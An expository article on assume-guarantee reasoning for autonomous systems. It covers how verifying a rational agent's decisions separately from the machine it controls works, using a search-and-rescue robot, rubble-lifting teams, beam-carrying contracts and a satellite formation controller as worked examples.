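# Assume-guarantee reasoning for autonomous systems: combining proofs about a decision-making agent with analysis of the machine it controls

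## Why the decision-maker is checked apart from the machine it controls

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of proving that a system works by proving things about its components one at a time. For each component, an engineer writes an assumption about everything outside it and a guarantee of what the component does whenever the assumption holds. Together they make a contract. Somebody must then discharge the assumption, that is, show by proof, test or other evidence that it holds. The idea comes from research around 1980 on programs that run side by side. Since the early 2010s, researchers have applied it to autonomous machines such as robots, satellites and cars.

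Autonomous machines often have two layers. At the bottom, feedback controllers read the sensors and adjust motors, valves or brakes. Above them, a program called the agent makes the choices a pilot or operator would otherwise make, such as where to go next or what to do about a leaking fuel line. Everything else (sensors, controllers, communications, physical body, surroundings) is the external system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) proposes verifying the agent on its own and writing down, as assumptions, whatever must be true of the external system for a wider result to hold. Its argument starts with the difficulty of modelling the whole machine at once.

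### The whole machine as one automaton

A hybrid system mixes discrete decisions with continuous physical change. The standard mathematical model of one is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* introduces with a thermostat that has one variable, the temperature x, and two modes, Off and On. Under the flow conditions, the temperature falls at the rate ẋ = −0.1x in Off and rises at ẋ = 5 − 0.1x in On. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. A jump condition, x < 19, allows the switch to On, and an invariant, x ≥ 18, forces it, because the automaton may not stay in Off below 18 degrees. In On, the switch back becomes possible above 21 degrees and compulsory at 22. The heater can therefore first come on at any time between about 0.5 and 1.05 time units after the start.

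Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a finite model for one that breaks a property. A variable such as temperature can take infinitely many values, so a model checker for hybrid automata works with regions, which are sets of values that a formula can describe. It starts with the region of values the variables may have when the system enters a mode, computes a region containing every value they can reach before the mode ends, applies the jump conditions, and carries the result into the next mode.

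Dennis and colleagues have four complaints about this, all from the standpoint of someone who wants to know whether the complicated decision-making program they have written is correct.

One reason is that the automaton is hard to divide into parts that can be analyzed separately. The region computed for a mode depends on the values at entry, which depend on the previous mode. Finding the entry values for a group of modes therefore requires exploring the other modes, so the tool often has to analyze the whole automaton at once. A change in one part can then invalidate earlier results about the others.

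Decidability is another limit. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Henzinger considers rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range, the range is the same in every mode, and no variable depends on another. He shows that an algorithm can check any finite-state property of these automata that ignores exact durations. A small change, such as letting the ranges differ between modes or letting a condition compare two variables, makes it undecidable in general whether the system can ever enter a given mode. Linear hybrid automata, which Dennis and colleagues name as the most frequently used fragment, allow both of these changes and so are undecidable too, although their paper's wording suggests otherwise. The thermostat falls outside this class because its rate of change depends on the temperature, and a linear flow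 condition may mention only rates of change.

Large discrete state spaces make matters worse. Conditions in a linear hybrid automaton are built from linear inequalities, so a logical inference that should take one step becomes a series of modes with identical physics. The checker may then need a separate state for each region of values in which it reaches each mode. To avoid this, modellers commonly replace the decision-making with a free choice among all the outcomes it might produce. This keeps the model small but gives false alarms, because the model includes situations that the real decision-maker would have ruled out. The model also no longer contains the decision logic, so it can't be used to check that logic.

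The last complaint is that the tool checks a model rather than the program itself. A hybrid automaton describes the computer and the physical world together, which makes it a poor language for writing software. To give a certifying authority evidence about the onboard code, someone would have to translate that code and a model of its surroundings into an automaton. Researchers have built such translators for the synchronous languages Lustre and Quartz, but Dennis and colleagues knew of none for agent programs.

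### What "opaque" means

Any model of the physical world simplifies it, and every simplification is an assumption. Dennis and colleagues call whole-system models opaque because these assumptions lie deep inside an executable object, where end users, and perhaps the modellers too, may not notice them.

Another of Henzinger's examples, a railway crossing, shows how this happens. The train, the gate and the gate's controller are three automata running in parallel. The train signals its approach at 1,000 metres, the gate takes ten seconds to close, and the controller reacts within u seconds. Which values of u keep the gate fully closed whenever the train is within ten metres of it? A train travelling at 50 metres per second covers the 990 metres in 19.8 seconds, so u can be as large as 9.8 seconds. That answer depends on the train's speed, which appears in neither the question nor the answer,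 but in a flow condition of the train automaton. The condition is easy to find among three small automata, but when a model has hundreds of conditions, a person who relies on the verdict "safe" may not know which of them it depends on.

The proposed solution is to take such facts out of the model and state them as premises of a theorem: *if* no train exceeds 50 metres per second, *then* the gate closes in time. Dennis and colleagues argue that the facts are easier to inspect in this form, but they support this with worked examples and did not test it on readers.

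### Agents with explicit reasons

The decision-maker in their systems is a rational agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. The words are technical. A belief is an item in the program's store of information about itself and its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or simply wrong. A goal is a state of affairs that the program is to bring about. An intention is a goal for which the program has already selected a plan. The programmer supplies the plans in advance. In GWENDOLEN, the language Dennis and colleagues use, a plan has the pattern

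`trigger : guard ← body`

where the trigger is usually a new belief or goal, the guard is a condition on what the agent currently believes and wants, and the body is a list of things to do. Take a spacecraft with a spare fuel line. The trigger might be the new belief that the line in use has ruptured, the guard that the agent does not believe the spare to be broken too, and the body an action that switches the valves. The agent never handles the pressure reading. A layer between controllers and agent turns a number such as 65.3 into a percept, a discrete item of information like "thruster broken", and passes on only that.

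Engineers like this style partly because the reasons for a choice stay available. After an accident or a near miss, an investigator can find out what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve. This also helps verification, because a property can refer to those reasons directly. The properties combine temporal operators, which describe the order of events, with operators that describe the agent's information and goals.

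| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| □ p | p is true at every moment from now on |
| ◇ p | p is true at some moment from now on |
| B p | p follows from the agent's present beliefs |
| G p | p is among the agent's goals |
| I p | p is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A p | the most recent action to change the surroundings was p, by this agent |
| P p | p is a percept that holds in the agent's environment |

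For the spacecraft, one might write □(B leak ⇒ ◇(B sealed ∨ I sealed)), which means that whenever the agent believes there is a leak, it will eventually either believe the leak is sealed or have a plan under way to seal it. The formula refers only to the agent's beliefs and plans, not to the actual fuel line.

To check such properties, Dennis and colleagues use program model checking, which searches the behaviours of the running program instead of those of a separate model. Their tool, AJPF, is built on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that records each point where execution could have gone differently, returns to it and tries the alternative. The agent program runs in a Java interpreter on this virtual machine, and the checker reads the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions from the interpreter's data structures. Checking the program itself avoids the risk that a modeller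 will misdescribe the agent. However, it is slow because a real program contains many more low-level steps than a model of it, and Dennis and colleagues call speed their most urgent problem. They do not tie the method to AJPF, and think an ordinary model checker for agents would work as well where a model is good enough.

### Letting any percept arrive

An agent reacts to percepts, so the checker has to supply some. Dennis and colleagues analyse the program to find which percepts could reach the agent, then let them arrive in any combination. When the agent looks for new information, the checker tries every combination in turn. A detailed simulation of the world would bring back the hidden assumptions.

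This is an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real component and possibly more. If a property holds for every combination, it also holds in the real surroundings, because their behaviour is among those tried. A failure is less conclusive, because it may come from a combination that never occurs. An agent version of the thermostat, for instance, would have to handle "too hot" and "too cold" at the same moment. Dennis and colleagues doubt that such contradictions are always unrealistic, since a faulty sensor can send them.

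The over-approximation makes the search large. Ten percepts that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations every time the agent looks, and in practice this forces the verifier to leave some percepts out. The over-approximation covers the real world only if the list of percepts is complete. Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists by hand and wanted to automate the job to avoid overlooking an input. Omitting a percept from the list assumes that it never arrives, and unless the report of the proof includes the list, that assumption is as well hidden as any in a hybrid automaton.

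### From facts to beliefs

Once the detailed model of the world has gone, the usual safety property □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", is out of reach, because the checker has no world in which to test it. Dennis and colleagues therefore change the target:

- safety: □¬bad becomes □B¬bad
- liveness (something good happens in the end): ◇good becomes ◇B good

They gloss the new safety property, □B¬bad, as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but strictly that is a different formula, □¬B bad. An agent with no beliefs satisfies □¬B bad but violates □B¬bad. AJPF's language allows B only in front of an atomic statement, so a programmer who wants the stronger property has to give "not bad" its own name, such as "safe", and require the agent to believe that.

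Either way, the change greatly weakens the guarantee, which now covers the agent's decisions but not their outcomes. If a verified heating agent's sensor is stuck at 20 degrees, the agent will leave the heater off while the pipes freeze, and that decision is correct given what the agent believes. An agent can likewise satisfy ◇B good by coming to believe it has succeeded when it has not.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they verify the agent's choices rather than the outcomes. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a machine together with its environment, so a promise about outcomes would rest on assumptions anyway, but that one can establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This is relevant when a machine replaces a pilot, because people are likely to ask whether it would decide as the pilot would have, given the same information.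 They add that in many of their applications engineers already trust the control system, and the decision-maker is the new and doubtful part. This defence is good for a satellite with well-understood thrusters, but much weaker for a machine whose perception is in doubt, because most of the risk then is that the agent's beliefs are false.

To get from beliefs back to facts, one adds an assumption that links them, for example that the agent believes the room is cold exactly when it is cold, and joins it by a rule of logic to what the model checker has shown. That makes the whole method a matter of five steps:

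1. Program or model the agent, and describe its interface: what can come in and what can go out.
2. Model check the agent inside the coarse over-approximation that the interface suggests. This establishes some property φ.
3. Where knowledge about the external system is available, write it as logical statements and derive further properties from these and φ.
4. If the agent changes, go back to step 1. If knowledge of the external system improves, revise step 3.
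5. For a group of agents, model check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The separation should save time in the fourth step, because model checking is slow and deduction is quick. An engineer who learns that a sensor is less reliable than everyone thought should only have to rewrite a premise and redo a short proof, unless the finding adds a percept to the list. In that case, the engineer has to run the model checker again.

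### Where the idea comes from

The assume-guarantee form is much older than its use on robots. In *Assumption/Commitment Rules for Networks of Asynchronously Communicating Agents*, Stølen, Dederichs and Weber find it in Hoare's logic for sequential programs, where a precondition restricts the states in which a program may start and a postcondition describes the states in which it may then stop. Programs that run alongside others need more than these two conditions, because their environment can interfere with them while they run. Misra and Chandy (1981) introduced a technique for breaking a network of communicating processes into parts, Jones (1983) introduced the rely-guarantee method, and Pnueli (1985) gave a version in temporal logic.

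Stølen and colleagues' first example of a contract is for a buffer with room for one item. The contract assumes that nobody sends an item while the buffer is full or requests one while it is empty. It guarantees that the buffer stores what it receives and hands it over on request. Stølen and colleagues quote Abadi and Lamport's reason for stating the assumption separately, which is that the guarantee would otherwise have to allow for arbitrary behaviour whenever the environment behaves incorrectly, making it too complicated to be practical. Abadi and Lamport were concerned with the length and shape of a specification. Dennis and colleagues have a similar concern about opaque models, but the hidden assumptions they worry about concern physics.

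If the contracts of two components each assume that the other component works, an argument that combines them can be circular and prove nothing. The rules for such cases therefore need extra conditions.

### Hybrid automata can be split too

Researchers who work with hybrid automata know all this, and their work makes the complaint about decomposition look overstated. Frehse, Stursberg and colleagues divide a large control system into communicating modules, each a linear hybrid automaton, and then use assumptions and commitments to combine model checking with deduction. Their method is similar to the five steps. Verimag's *PHAVer*, a model checker for hybrid automata, directly supports compositional and assume-guarantee reasoning, though its latest version dates from February 2007 and the successor now recommended on its web page is PHAVerLite. Dennis and colleagues describe PHAVer's basic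 technique, replacing one subsystem with an abstraction, as substantially similar to their own.

Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*, added the technique to SpaceEx, a checker for affine dynamics, a class that does include the thermostat. Write H₁ for the plant (the physical process under control), H₂ for its controller, ∥ for "running together with" and ⊨ for "satisfies". Their rule is then:

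- H₁ ∥ A ⊨ P
- H₂ ⊨ A
- therefore H₁ ∥ H₂ ⊨ P

If the plant has property P when combined with any controller that satisfies assumption A, and the actual controller satisfies A, then the two together have P. In a toy example, the controller sets a speed of 1, 2 or 3 every ten seconds, so a checker that follows each choice has 3ⁿ branches to explore after n rounds. Replacing the three options with "some speed between 1 and 3" removes almost all the branching. This coarse version is still enough to show that the plant, starting from zero, cannot reach position 4,000 within 1,000 seconds, because even at top speed it gets only to 3,000. If the coarse version produces a false alarm, the tool splits the merged option and repeats the check.

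The technique usually saves time. Bogomolov and colleagues tested it on 36 versions of a problem about liquid flowing through connected tanks, with 17 to 21 continuous variables, and it was faster than the undivided analysis in 33. In one run, the time fell from 609 seconds to 158. In the worst case, seven rounds of splitting increased the time from 707 seconds to 2,159.

These results do not settle the matter against Dennis and colleagues, for two reasons. First, the controllers in the tests step through a fixed schedule with at most six options at a time, and they have no beliefs or goals. The tests therefore show that a hybrid automaton can be split, but not how the tools would handle complicated reasoning, or the program itself in place of a model. Second, the assumption A is an automaton that the tool builds for its own use. It holds of the controller by construction, so no one has to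 prove it separately, but no one reads it either. Splitting a proof into assumptions and guarantees does not by itself open the assumptions to scrutiny. Someone has to write them as statements that a person can understand and dispute.

Theorem provers are another way to deal with the physics. KeYmaera, the best-known prover for hybrid systems in this literature, can express conditions that linear hybrid automata cannot, and its proofs divide naturally into parts. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge both advantages, but note that the proofs require time and highly skilled users, and that KeYmaera's language for describing systems is so low-level that complicated decision-making is cumbersome to write in it.

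## A search and rescue robot, and the rule that joins two proofs

The smallest example of the method is a robot that searches for an earthquake survivor. Dennis and colleagues, who first published their paper in a journal in 2014, simplified it from RoboCup Rescue, a common test scenario for mobile robots. One person lies somewhere among collapsed buildings in an area of three by three squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. Dennis and colleagues wrote the program to illustrate their method, so it shows how the steps fit together but gives little evidence of how well they work on software written for another purpose.

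### The robot's program

The agent has a single goal, which is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. It keeps trying its plans for this goal until it has that belief. Its choice of plan depends on what it believes at the time:

- If it has no belief about where it is, it picks an unchecked square and goes there.
- If it believes there is a human in its present square, it records the human as found.
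- If it sees nobody and another square is unchecked, it marks its present square as empty and goes to the unchecked one.
- If it sees nobody and no other square is unchecked, it marks its present square as empty.
- If it believes the whole area is empty, it concludes that it can leave.

The agent's belief that a human is in view can come only from the sensor. Its belief about its own position comes from the program, which writes the new square into the agent's store of beliefs whenever it orders a move. No sensor confirms that the robot has arrived. The sighting of a human is therefore the only percept that AJPF has to supply or withhold.

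### What AJPF proved

One of the properties that Dennis and colleagues verified concerns leaving. Whenever the agent believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The rest of the argument depends on a different property:

□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

In words, if the robot never believes it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares, it believes at some point that it is there. AJPF's property language cannot express "for every square", so the formula lists all nine, and a larger grid would need a new run. Dennis and colleagues give no run time or state count for this example.

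The paper also prints the nine-part formula with its brackets in a different place, as □(¬B human ⇒ …). That version means that whenever the robot sees nobody, it will go on to visit every square. The program does not do this, because a robot that finds the human in the second square stops there, even though it saw nobody in the first. The paper's English sentence and its input to a theorem prover both have the narrower reading, so the wide brackets are almost certainly a slip. A reader who checks formulas for hidden assumptions has to notice such slips, because moving one bracket here makes a true statement about the program false.

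The property would still hold if the robot's wheels failed, because the program records each move when it orders it.

### From beliefs to a rescue

Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the external system to conclude that the robot really finds the human. The term *together* means that the robot and the human are in the same square.

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sensors | □(B human ⇔ together) | The robot believes it sees the human exactly when they are in the same square |
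| Correct movement | □(B at(x,y) ⇔ at(robot,x,y)), for every square | The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there |
| Stationary human | □at(human,x,y), for some square | The human stays in one square throughout |

The conclusion is ◇(B human ∧ together), meaning that at some moment the robot and the human are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. To prove this, let h be the square where the human lies. Either the robot believes at some moment that it sees the human, or it never does.

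If it ever does, then by the sensor assumption the robot and the human are in the same square at that moment, so the robot has found the human.

Now suppose it never does. AJPF's property then applies, so at some moment the robot believes it is in h. By the movement assumption, it is in h at that moment. The human is there too, having never moved. By the sensor assumption, the robot then believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. This case therefore can't arise, and the robot always finds the human.

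Dennis and colleagues also used the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, to confirm the proof automatically for the nine squares. They replaced each belief and each fact with a letter that is true or false at each moment. This took 28 letters: one for seeing the human, and nine each for where the robot believes it is, where it really is and where the human is. The proof requires no theory of belief, because AJPF has already dealt with the part of the problem that depends on how the agent forms its beliefs.

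The proof uses both directions of the sensor assumption, since a false alarm would break the case where the robot sees someone and a missed detection would break the case where it sees no one. It uses only one direction of the movement assumption, that if the robot believes it is in a square, it is there. The proof doesn't need the converse, that the robot always knows which square it is in, so an engineer could delete that half and have less to test.

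The remaining half is still hard to satisfy in a collapsed building. If rubble blocks a square, the robot may order a move and record its arrival without ever getting there. The theorem doesn't cover that situation, as the formula makes fairly clear.

### A human who moves

Suppose the human can crawl. The robot searches row by row, back and forth, and has one square left to check, the corner (2,2), where the human is. While the robot is in (2,1), the human moves up to (1,2), which the robot checked earlier. The robot then enters the corner, sees nobody, decides that the area is empty and leaves without the human, even though its sensor was right every time and every move succeeded.

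The proof fails at the step "the human is there too". AJPF's property gives a moment when the robot is in the corner, and the human was certainly there at some moment, but the two moments may differ. In general, ◇p and ◇q do not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

Dennis and colleagues emphasize this because the proof fails unless someone writes down that the human stays put. In a simulated rescue site, the same assumption could go unnoticed because nobody had programmed the human to move. The example supports their claim about written assumptions, but the prover exposes only gaps between the stated premises and the stated conclusion. It can't detect a simplification already built into the vocabulary, such as the division of the ground into squares.

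### The general rule

The same argument works for any agent and any external system. Call the agent R and the external system Π. Let ψ be the assumption and φ the property that the whole machine should have. Dennis and colleagues state the rule when they turn to satellites:

- R ⊨ ψ ⇒ φ
- Π ⊨ ψ
- therefore R and Π together ⊨ φ

For the search robot, ψ is the three assumptions joined by "and", and φ is the claim that the robot eventually finds the human. The property AJPF verified and the proof by cases together establish the first line. The second line requires other methods, and Dennis and colleagues do not try to establish it for this robot.

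It is easiest to see why the rule holds in the setting of Cimatti and Tonetta's *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design*, which treats a component as a set of behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of how the values of all the shared variables change over time. A component satisfies a property if every behaviour in its set does. When two components run together, only the behaviours that both allow remain, so the combined system is the intersection of the two sets. Any behaviour of R and Π together is a behaviour of R, so it satisfies ψ ⇒ φ. It is also a behaviour of Π, so it satisfies ψ. It therefore satisfies φ.

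This reasoning covers only properties that must hold in every run. It does not cover "the robot reaches the exit in some run", which may be true of the agent alone but false of the whole machine, because the external system may prevent that run.

The same word must also have the same meaning in both components' proofs. Suppose the camera's engineers prove that it reports anyone within two metres, while the agent's proof uses "human" for anyone in the same five-metre-wide square. The formulas are identical, but a person lying four metres away in that square fits the agent's definition and not the camera's. Similarly, "always" has different meanings if the agent's proof counts a moment for each step of the program and the motor's proof counts one for each completed movement.

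Finally, at least one behaviour must satisfy the assumption ψ. If none does, then R ⊨ ψ ⇒ φ is true for every φ, including "the robot finds the human" and "the robot never finds the human". The rule stays correct, because no working machine could satisfy its second line. But someone who accepts ψ without proving the second line could mistake the first line for evidence that φ holds. Checking that ψ can be satisfied is not enough to prevent this, since ψ can still conflict with what the agent does.

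### An assumption that the program breaks

The search robot has this problem if one takes the movement assumption literally. Dennis and colleagues do not discuss the point, which is an inference from their printed program. When the robot moves on from a square where it sees nobody, the plan carries out these steps in order:

`+empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1)`

The plus sign adds a belief and the minus sign removes one, so the agent starts to believe that it is in the new square before it orders the move. Between those two steps the robot is still in the old square, so □(B at(x,y) ⇔ at(robot,x,y)) is false. The plan for the robot's first move has the same order, so the assumption is false in every run in which the robot moves. Read literally, the theorem covers only runs in which the robot finds the human without moving.

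The formula could reasonably be repaired by requiring beliefs and facts to agree only when a plan has finished, but it doesn't include that condition. A real move also takes time, and the belief is false until the robot arrives. If `move_to` returns control to the program as soon as the wheels start to turn, the agent may read its sensor while the robot is still in the old square, detect nobody and mark the new square as empty. AJPF would not detect the error, because its property would still be true of the agent's beliefs.

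The order was probably not deliberate. In the same paper, the program for a second robot, which lifts rubble, commands the move first and adds the belief afterwards.

A weaker assumption saves the proof without any change to the program. It has two parts:

- If the agent ever believes it is in a square, then at some time it orders a move to that square.
- Every move that the agent orders brings the robot to the square eventually.

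If the robot never sees the human, it believes at some moment that it is in h. It therefore orders a move to h at some time and gets there. The human is still there, so the argument continues as before. The sensor assumption needs similar treatment, because the program reads the sensor only at intervals. It is enough to assume that the robot eventually sees the human once they share a square, if it stays there long enough for a reading, and that it never has a false alarm.

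The division also clarifies who has to check what. The order to move is part of the program, so AJPF can check the statement about it (assuming the agent starts with no belief about its position, as its first plan suggests). Whether the robot arrives depends on the motors and the ground, which engineers can test. The original assumption mixed the two by equating a belief that the program writes with a fact about the world, so testing the motors alone could not have discharged it.

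This is evidence both for and against the method's main claim. A reader can find the fault without a tool, from one line of logic and four steps of a plan. But the theorem prover correctly accepted the proof, because theorem provers do not compare assumptions with programs.

### Two robots and a message

The rubble-lifting robot makes the example into a team. The searcher, s, finds the human and sends a message to the lifter, l, which comes and clears the rubble. Dennis and colleagues check each robot separately in AJPF, feeding it arbitrary percepts and messages, and write the reliability of the radio as an assumption:

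| Part | Statement | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₛ sent) | AJPF |
| Radio | □(Bₛ sent ⇒ ◇Bₗ received) | Assumption |
| Lifter | □(Bₗ received ⇒ ◇Bₗ free) | AJPF |
| Team | □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₗ free) | Deduction |

Suppose the searcher believes at some moment that it has found the human. At that moment or later, it believes it has sent the message. After that the lifter believes it has received the message, and after that it believes the human is free. The chain needs the "always" at the front of each statement because each link has to apply at whatever moment the previous one ends. If the lifter's statement held only at the start, it would not cover a message that arrived a minute later. The nuclear inspection rover discussed later has a longer chain, with a contract for every software part.

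Checking the robots separately saves work. A model checker that runs both at once may have to consider every state of one with every state of the other. If each has 1,000 states, that may mean a million combinations, while two separate checks cover 2,000 states in total. But the separate checks need an extra assumption about the radio, which someone has to discharge.

However, the deduction proves less than it appears to. In the version that Dennis and colleagues gave to the theorem prover, "sent" and "received" are each represented by a single letter, with no coordinates. The proof therefore doesn't show that the lifter goes to the right square, and every line would still hold if a garbled message named the wrong one. It also shows only that the lifter *believes* the human is free, which in the simplest program it believes because it has moved some rubble.

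A more careful lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF can no longer show that this lifter will eventually believe the human is free, because the sensors may never report that. Dennis and colleagues could instead verify that if the lifter believes a human is in a certain square, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe it has done so. To recover the earlier result, they assume □(Iₗ free ⇒ ◇Bₗ clear), meaning that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

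That single line covers how much rubble there is, how much the arm can lift, how long the battery lasts and whether the sensor works. The proof clearly depends on it, but someone has to break the line into parts before an engineer can test it.

### Promises that wait for each other

The statements in the team's chain run in one direction, from searcher to radio to lifter. Trouble starts when they run in a circle. Imagine two robots that have to lift a beam, one at each end, with these contracts:

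- Left robot: if the right robot eventually lifts, the left robot eventually lifts.
- Right robot: if the left robot eventually lifts, the right robot eventually lifts.

Using each robot's guarantee to discharge the other's assumption does not prove that the beam goes up. If both robots stand still forever, both assumptions are false, so neither robot has to do anything and neither breaks its contract.

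Cimatti and Tonetta give a test that catches this mistake. When a designer splits a system into parts, each part's assumption must follow from the assumption about the whole system together with the contracts of the other parts. Each of those contracts means only that its guarantee holds if its assumption holds. Here, the left robot's assumption that the right robot eventually lifts does not follow from "if the left robot eventually lifts, the right robot eventually lifts", so the split fails the test. The test also requires that the contracts of the parts together imply the contract of the whole, and the split fails this requirement for the same reason.

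Now suppose the robots are already carrying the beam and the danger is that one of them lets go. Divide time into steps numbered from 0, and use these contracts instead:

- Left robot: it holds the beam at step 0, and it holds the beam at step n + 1 if the right robot has held it at every step up to n.
- Right robot: the same, with left and right exchanged.

These contracts are just as circular, but here we can prove by induction that both robots always hold the beam. Both hold it at step 0, and if both have held it at every step up to n, each contract requires its robot to hold it at step n + 1. In effect, neither robot may let go unless the other already has.

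Safety and liveness contracts fail in different ways. Stølen and colleagues define a safety property as one whose violation always shows up after a finite time, and a liveness property as one that any finite history can be extended to satisfy. If a robot drops the beam, we can find the first moment that happened and check which contract was broken then. But a robot that never lifts the beam might still have lifted it later at every step, so there is no first moment of failure for an induction over time to use.

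The one-step delay also matters, because if each robot had to hold the beam at step n only when the other was holding it at that same step, both could let go at step 0 without breaking a contract. A circular argument about safety therefore needs contracts that refer to earlier steps. In the rules of Stølen and colleagues for components whose outputs feed back into their inputs, the extra condition is an invariant, like the one a programmer uses to prove a while-loop correct.

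Fixing the lifting contracts requires one robot to start without waiting for the other. If the left robot always lifts within ten seconds and the right robot lifts within five seconds of the left, the beam is up within fifteen. Such circular dependencies are harder to spot in a large system than in a pair of robots. A small change would create one in the rescue team. If the searcher sent its message only after the lifter reported that it was ready, and the lifter reported this only after receiving the message, each program could pass its own check while both robots kept waiting and the human stayed under the rubble.

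### Computing contracts and invariants

People wrote all of these contracts by hand. Recent work tries to automate parts of this, which would help most with components such as neural networks, where nobody can work out the right assumption just by reading the code.

Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate proofs like the beam-carrying one. An inductive invariant is a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the desired safety property. In the beam example, "both robots have held it so far" is such a formula. In a large system, invariants become long and hard to find because every step of every component has to preserve them. Dardik and Kang divide the system into components, give each a contract, and search for a local invariant that only the component's own steps have to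 preserve. Joining all the local invariants with "and" then gives an invariant of the whole system.

The running example is a toy version of two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to commit or abort a transaction. A manager orders the commit only after every database has reported that it is prepared. The safety property is that no database aborts while another commits. The proof can treat the manager and the databases separately. For the manager, it is enough to show that it never orders both a commit and an abort, and never orders a commit before all the databases are prepared. For the databases, it is enough to show that none aborts on its own after reporting that it is prepared.

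Dardik and Kang applied the method to the full two-phase commit protocol and to an industrial protocol that runs at MongoDB, a database company. They report evidence that working component by component can be faster than searching for one global invariant. No existing automatic technique could handle the MongoDB protocol, but they found an invariant for it semi-automatically, with human help. An inductive invariant establishes only safety, so it could show that the robots never drop the beam but not that the searcher eventually finds the human.

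Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compute the contracts themselves and can handle some liveness. Their procedure, added to the open-source contract-based design tool Pacti, can combine two components' contracts into one for the pair. It can also compute what a missing component must do from the contracts for the whole system and an existing component. The contracts must be in a restricted form called GR(1), which allows conditions on the initial state, conditions that always hold (□p) and conditions that hold infinitely often (□◇p). GR(1) does not directly allow the search robot's plain "eventually", but an extra variable that records whether the event has happened would make it expressible.

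Their main example is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor commands a speed, and one second later the vehicle's actual speed is within 0.5 metres per second of the command. The vehicle should never travel fast enough to come within one metre of the obstacle's last measured position in the next second. To ensure this, the supervisor should guarantee that its command in metres per second does not exceed the distance to that position in metres minus 1.5. For example, if the obstacle is five metres away, the speed may be at most 4 metres per second, so a command of at most 3.5 is enough.

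Narter and colleagues also had to correct an assumption in an earlier version by Zhang and colleagues, which was that urgent traffic conditions clear infinitely often and that warning conditions do too. Both can be true while the two kinds of condition alternate forever, leaving the vehicle no chance to move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both are absent at the same time infinitely often. The same mistake arose with the moving human, where two necessary conditions could each occur without ever occurring together.

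The difficult part of the computation is removing variables that only the components use, such as the commanded speed, so that the resulting contract includes only what is visible from outside. An exact answer may not fit the GR(1) form. An existing technique returns it as an automaton, whereas Narter and colleagues accept an approximate answer to get a formula. The formula is probably better for people who want to read their assumptions. Computation time rises quickly with the number of variables to remove. On one family of problems with true-or-false variables, the time to compute an assumption grew from 0.06 seconds with two variables to 27 seconds with six, and it exceeded ten minutes with eight. With real-number variables, it stayed under 0.8 seconds for up to eight.

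Because of the approximation, a computed assumption may be stronger than necessary but is never too weak. Sometimes it is far too strong, because the procedure covers only a limited stretch of time and can miss a fact that depends on the previous step. In one small example from Narter and colleagues, the exact assumption is a modest condition on two variables, but their procedure returns "false", which no external system can satisfy. An engineer would have to notice this before using the result, because any guarantee follows from a false assumption.

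## Satellites in formation, with the assumptions read from the code

The search robot existed only to illustrate the method. Dennis and colleagues also tried to verify a program that controls satellites flying in formation, which they had already written and tested for a separate project. This program is therefore a better test of how well the method works on software that wasn't written to suit it, although the same group developed both.

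Satellites in low Earth orbit, about 250 to 2,000 kilometres up, need autonomy in practice. They circle the planet in about 90 minutes and are in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each pass. If a fuel line bursts at any other time, the satellite must respond without help from the ground. In this example, each satellite must reach a given position in a formation and stay there. It has thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines, one of them a spare.

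### Four engines

The control software has four parts, which Dennis and colleagues call engines:

- The physical engine is the feedback controller. It reads the sensors and operates the thrusters and valves in real time.
- The continuous engine does numerical work on request, such as calculating a path to a position.
- The abstraction engine translates between numbers and symbols.
- The reasoning engine is the rational agent.

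The physical and continuous engines run in MATLAB, while the agent and the abstraction engine are GWENDOLEN programs. The agent has no direct contact with the MATLAB engines. It sends orders through the abstraction engine and receives information as shared beliefs, which are symbolic statements in a common store that both GWENDOLEN programs can read and change.

The response to a burst fuel line shows how the parts work together. The physical engine reports the pressures, current and voltage of thruster x. If the output pressure is below 1, the abstraction engine adds the shared belief `broken(x)`. If the thruster is still on its first fuel line, the agent's plan for this belief is to order `change_line(x)`. The abstraction engine turns that order into valve settings, records that the thruster now uses line 2, waits for the change to take effect and removes `broken(x)`. If the pressure is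 still low at the next reading, the abstraction engine adds the belief again.

### Reading the percepts from the code

The architecture makes it easy to list what can reach the agent from outside. Sensor data can become a shared belief only through the abstraction engine, whose code uses two special commands to add and remove shared beliefs. Dennis and colleagues looked for these commands and found four kinds of percept:

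| Shared belief | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `close_to(Pos)` | The satellite is close to position Pos |
| `broken(X)` | Thruster X is broken |
| `thruster_bank_line(X,B,L)` | Thruster X is in bank B and uses fuel line L |
| `get_close_to(Pos,P)` | P is a plan for moving to position Pos |

The agent's only other inputs are messages from other agents, which Dennis and colleagues found by looking for `send` instructions in those agents' programs. Anyone with the code and a text editor could repeat both searches, which improves on a list that depends on what a verifier happens to think of. However, the searches do not account for unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious agents, which Dennis and colleagues state they did not consider.

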